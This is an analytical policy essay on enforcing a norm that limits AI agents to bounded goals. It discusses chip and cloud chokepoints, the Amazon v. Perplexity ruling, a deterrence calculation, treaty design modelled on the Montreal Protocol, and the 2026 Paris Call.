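*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. In 2025 Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of a machine needed to produce those processors. China had an emerging supply chain of its own. Governments already use this chokepoint. American export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, for example, have covered dozens of countries. But a chip maker sells its product long before anyone gives an agent a goal. Refusing to sell chips also works slowly, because the buyer's existing chips stay useful for a few years.

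Cloud companies and model developers deal with deployers more directly and can close an account at once. A deployer can avoid both by running an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, on its own hardware. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a mid-sized firm could afford. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using models already released. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. An excluded deployer might therefore lose less than a year of progress.

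In June 2026 the American government used a model developer as a chokepoint. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with a government directive, although the company did not think the government's security concern justified the shutdown. The directive was unrelated to customers' goals, and the shutdown affected customers who had done nothing wrong. The dispute also increased European distrust of American dominance in AI. Governments that fear such a cutoff have reason to develop their own suppliers, which would weaken the chokepoint.

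A payment firm could enforce the spending cap without excluding anybody. If a deployer gives its agent a card with a $50,000 limit, the bank declines further purchases once the agent has spent that much. A second card from another bank would get around the limit.

An insurer that refuses a deployer loses the premium but avoids the claims, so insurers might decline to cover open-ended agents, or charge more for them, without any agreement among themselves. This would put pressure on deployers only if they needed insurance, for example because courts held them liable for what their agents did.

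### Amazon against Perplexity

Online platforms have already gone to court to keep AI agents out. Amazon's public dispute with the AI company Perplexity began in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026, Amazon won a court order that kept the assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on 4 August.

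Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping assistant under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits intentional access to a protected computer without authorisation. The decision depended on how the assistant works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and not a person, so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason.

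No federal appeals court had applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to AI agents before, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges also thought that a ban would reduce consumer choice and needlessly hold back a new technology (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Their August ruling sent the lawsuit back to the lower court. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

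McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, emphasises that the ruling is narrow. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and they noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Platforms have won similar cases. The Ninth Circuit held the aggregator Power Ventures liable for its use of Facebook, and in 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped brokers quickly buy scarce tickets.

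A platform can still close the account of a customer who uses an open-ended agent. But on facts like these, it cannot use the computer-fraud law to stop the company that supplies the agent. Finding and banning customers one at a time is more work than stopping the supplier.

Amazon was also not trying to enforce anything like the restraint norm. A shopper who tells the assistant to find and buy a kettle has given it a bounded goal, which the norm would allow. A retailer may have commercial reasons to refuse agents, since shopping software may ignore advertisements. Those reasons apply equally to limited-ambition agents, and they would not stop the retailer from running an open-ended agent itself.

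### How much exclusion would deter

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an open-ended agent adds 20% to a firm's revenue for one year. The chance of detection is p. If suppliers and platforms then exclude the firm, it loses a share s of its ordinary revenue for d years. Leaving aside costs and delays, exclusion deters the firm when

p × s × d > 0.2

| Chance of detection (p) | Revenue lost (s) | Years excluded (d) | Expected loss | Enough to deter? |
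|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.24 | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | no |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.225 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.08 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.24 | yes |

A one-year ban should deter a firm that makes 80% of its sales through one platform. If the platform accounts for only half of its sales, the ban has to last more than 16 months to deter it. The firm may also win back some customers elsewhere. If it recovers half of the lost sales, s falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the expected loss in the first row drops to 0.12.

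Mistakes weaken deterrence too. If platforms wrongly exclude an honest firm with probability f, honesty no longer guarantees safety, and the condition becomes

(p − f) × s × d > 0.2

With f at 0.1, the first row gives only 0.16, and the firm is better off cheating. Such mistakes are likely if platforms act on suspicious behaviour without checking the agent's logs.

A start-up that hopes to multiply its revenue has much to gain and little to lose, so even a long ban may not deter it.

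Platforms could raise s by jointly excluding a violator, but companies that refuse a customer together may be sued. The Enhanced Games sued swimming's federation over its exclusion rule, though the judge dismissed the case. The norm might also worry competition authorities. In the earlier example of two sales firms, both earned more under the norm partly because they did not undercut each other's prices, so their customers paid more. A legal requirement would protect firms better than a private agreement to compete less fiercely.

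### What a limited goal costs

Substitutes for CFCs added little to the price of a refrigerator, so the gain from cheating was small. It is not known whether limited-ambition agents are an equally cheap substitute. No published work appears to compare the same agent doing the same business task with and without a bounded goal.

For many tasks, deployers should lose nothing by limiting the agent, because an agent that has bought the kettle has nothing left to do. Companies already sell agents for such errands. In the sales example, the limited agent wins its 200th customer on day 60 of a 90-day quarter. At the same pace, an open-ended agent would have 300 by day 90, so stopping leaves the firm with a third fewer customers.

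A manager could avoid most of that loss by setting a new target on day 61. But a deployer that renews the task whenever it ends is running something close to an open-ended agent that a human approves every two months. That approval may still be valuable, since somebody has to review what the agent has done and decide whether it should continue. If renewal becomes automatic, the limit hardly restrains the deployer and causes it almost no loss.

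Limits on AI agents probably hurt a firm most where firms compete for the same gains, as trading firms do, because a rival's agent can take whatever the limited agent passes up.

DuPont expected to profit from CFC substitutes, but AI developers have less reason to favour limited-ambition agents. They commonly charge businesses by usage, so an agent that stops earns them less than one that continues. Developers could charge extra for agents with audited limits, but few deployers would pay unless customers, insurers or governments demanded them.

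A rule about goals would still require giving up less than a rule about capabilities. Scher and colleagues propose a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required. They acknowledge that their plan would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, imposing costs on industry and giving up America's technological lead. Under the restraint norm, deployers could keep using the best models available.

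### Paying deployers and states

The Multilateral Fund lowered the cost of giving up CFCs by paying to convert factories. Similar payments would do less to keep AI deployers compliant, because converting a factory back to CFCs is expensive, while a deployer could take the money and rewrite its agent's instruction in a minute. The payment would discourage cheating only because the deployer might lose it. If compliant firms in the example receive payments worth 10% of their revenue, with p at 0.3, s at 0.5 and d at 1, the expected loss from cheating rises from 0.15 to 0.18, which is still too little to deter it.

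The fund's administrators would also struggle to decide how much to pay. They could look up the price of a new production line, but nobody can observe what a firm would have earned with an agent it did not run, and deployers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate that figure.

Payments are better suited to persuading states to join. Scher and colleagues suggest offering benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A government with few chips of its own might value that access more than its firms' freedom to run open-ended agents, and the providers could withdraw it if the government stopped enforcing the norm. Under their proposal, the United States and China would together fund the treaty's regular budget at first. The United States has withheld dues from the World Anti-Doping Agency, which shows the danger of relying on so few contributors.

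### Trade bans and participation thresholds

A trade ban works only if customs officers can recognise the banned goods. The parties to the Montreal Protocol dropped the idea of banning goods made with CFCs, partly because the solvents left no trace in finished electronics. Likewise, inspectors can't determine with certainty from an advertising campaign what goal the agent that designed it had. Chips are easier to control, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would deny them to outsiders.

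The draft treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Parties could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to non-parties. Sales of chip-making equipment, even to parties, would need approval from an executive council, initially the United States and China, because otherwise a state could join, build up a chip industry and leave. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though members could end that access too.

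Before leaving, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans threatened a departing state with the loss of suppliers and customers but let it keep its factories.

Under the draft, a party accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on AI facilities. As a last resort, any party can also take Protective Actions by itself if it has credible evidence that a state, whether a party or not, is trying to build superintelligence. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action.

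The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself, much as Russia used its veto to protect Syria. The right to act alone avoids that veto but risks a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is currently no political will for such an agreement.

Little of this would suit a norm about agents' goals. The draft mainly restricts training and research, and its definition of the methods used to create advanced models leaves out prompting (giving a model written instructions). A government's threat of an airstrike over a sales agent would not be credible. A chip embargo is more plausible, but it would deprive a country's hospitals and universities of new hardware because its government had let some firms run open-ended agents.

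A minimum participation clause is easier to adapt to AI. The Montreal Protocol's clause was based on consumption of the controlled chemicals, and one for AI could be based on computing capacity. If the norm bound nobody until states with two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity had ratified it, early signatories would run little risk. But a state with more than a third of that capacity, which the United States probably has, could block the norm by staying out.

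Scher and colleagues think no AI agreement can work without both the United States and China. They estimate that if only the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Firms could also use thresholds, each pledging to run only limited-ambition agents once competitors with, say, 70% of sales in its market had made the same pledge. This would spare the first signatories the losses that early members faced in the tipping example for trade bans, but it would not stop a firm from signing and then cheating.

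### Reputation and the Paris Call

Finke considers an agreement with much weaker penalties, in which NATO's members and China limit the computing power used to train AI but cannot switch off one another's systems. The great powers would face only minor material penalties, so Finke expects their main reason to comply to be protecting their reputations. This conclusion follows from the scenario's assumptions, not from evidence of how states behave. Finke adds that reputation matters more if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain.

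Finke also favours letting signatories withdraw with four months' notice instead of the 12 in the draft treaty. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so a longer wait could let an outsider catch up while the signatories were still bound. But a shorter notice period also makes it easier to leave for a competitive advantage.

American AI companies have also made promises that depend on reputation, such as the September accord with President Trump, which Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes as "morally binding". A little-known sales firm has less of a public image to protect than a famous laboratory, and its clients may even like an agent that never stops selling.

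The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, also has few penalties. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) first listed six governments and ten companies. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

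The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down the operations they control. They also promise to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories commit to complying strictly with safety standards, but national authorities decide which standards count. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the text on the French presidency's website, adds verification to the urgent priorities in the Canadian version, but the declaration does not create an inspectorate.

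*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories set no common limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

The Paris Call does not restrict the goals that deployers give their agents. The promised shutdown mechanisms could help enforce a later rule restricting those goals, but the missing signatures would be a serious gap. If OpenAI and Anthropic refused to serve open-ended agents, a deployer could switch to Google's Gemini.

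### Could a leading state or laboratory become this norm's Russia?

Sports federations could exclude Russia because they controlled the competitions its athletes wanted to enter. In AI, the powerful actors most likely to defect control many of the chokepoints themselves. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, develops models and sells advertising, so it could run an open-ended agent with little help from other companies. The United States has stayed out of the Paris Call. If its government saw open-ended agents as a commercial or military advantage, it could shield the companies that ran them, as Russia shielded the Moscow laboratory.

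Even the United States needs foreign suppliers. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, has signed the Paris Call and could in principle stop exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. But it would lose valuable trade and anger an ally, and the machines already installed would keep making chips. Like a ban on trading permits under the Kyoto Protocol, this penalty would hurt the country that imposed it.

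A laboratory is easier to restrain than a state. Although Anthropic disagreed with the American government in June 2026, it took its models offline. Chinese authorities could likewise close secret CFC plants once they chose to act. Both examples depended on a government that wanted to intervene.

A leading state might also want restraint out of self-interest. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would endanger everyone, including the country that built it. If leaders believed that, they would need little outside pressure, just as the United States had reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. The argument is weaker for an ordinary open-ended agent, since the firm that runs it keeps the profit and much of the harm falls on others. But the restraint norm would restrict a leading state less than a limit on training would. American laboratories could follow it and still keep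 their lead over China by continuing to build better models.

The norm might survive one powerful violator, as the ban on chemical weapons has so far. But most states gain little from poison gas, so they can keep to that ban even when another state breaks it. If open-ended agents proved much more profitable, firms competing with the violator would lose business while they held back, and would press their own governments to drop the rule.
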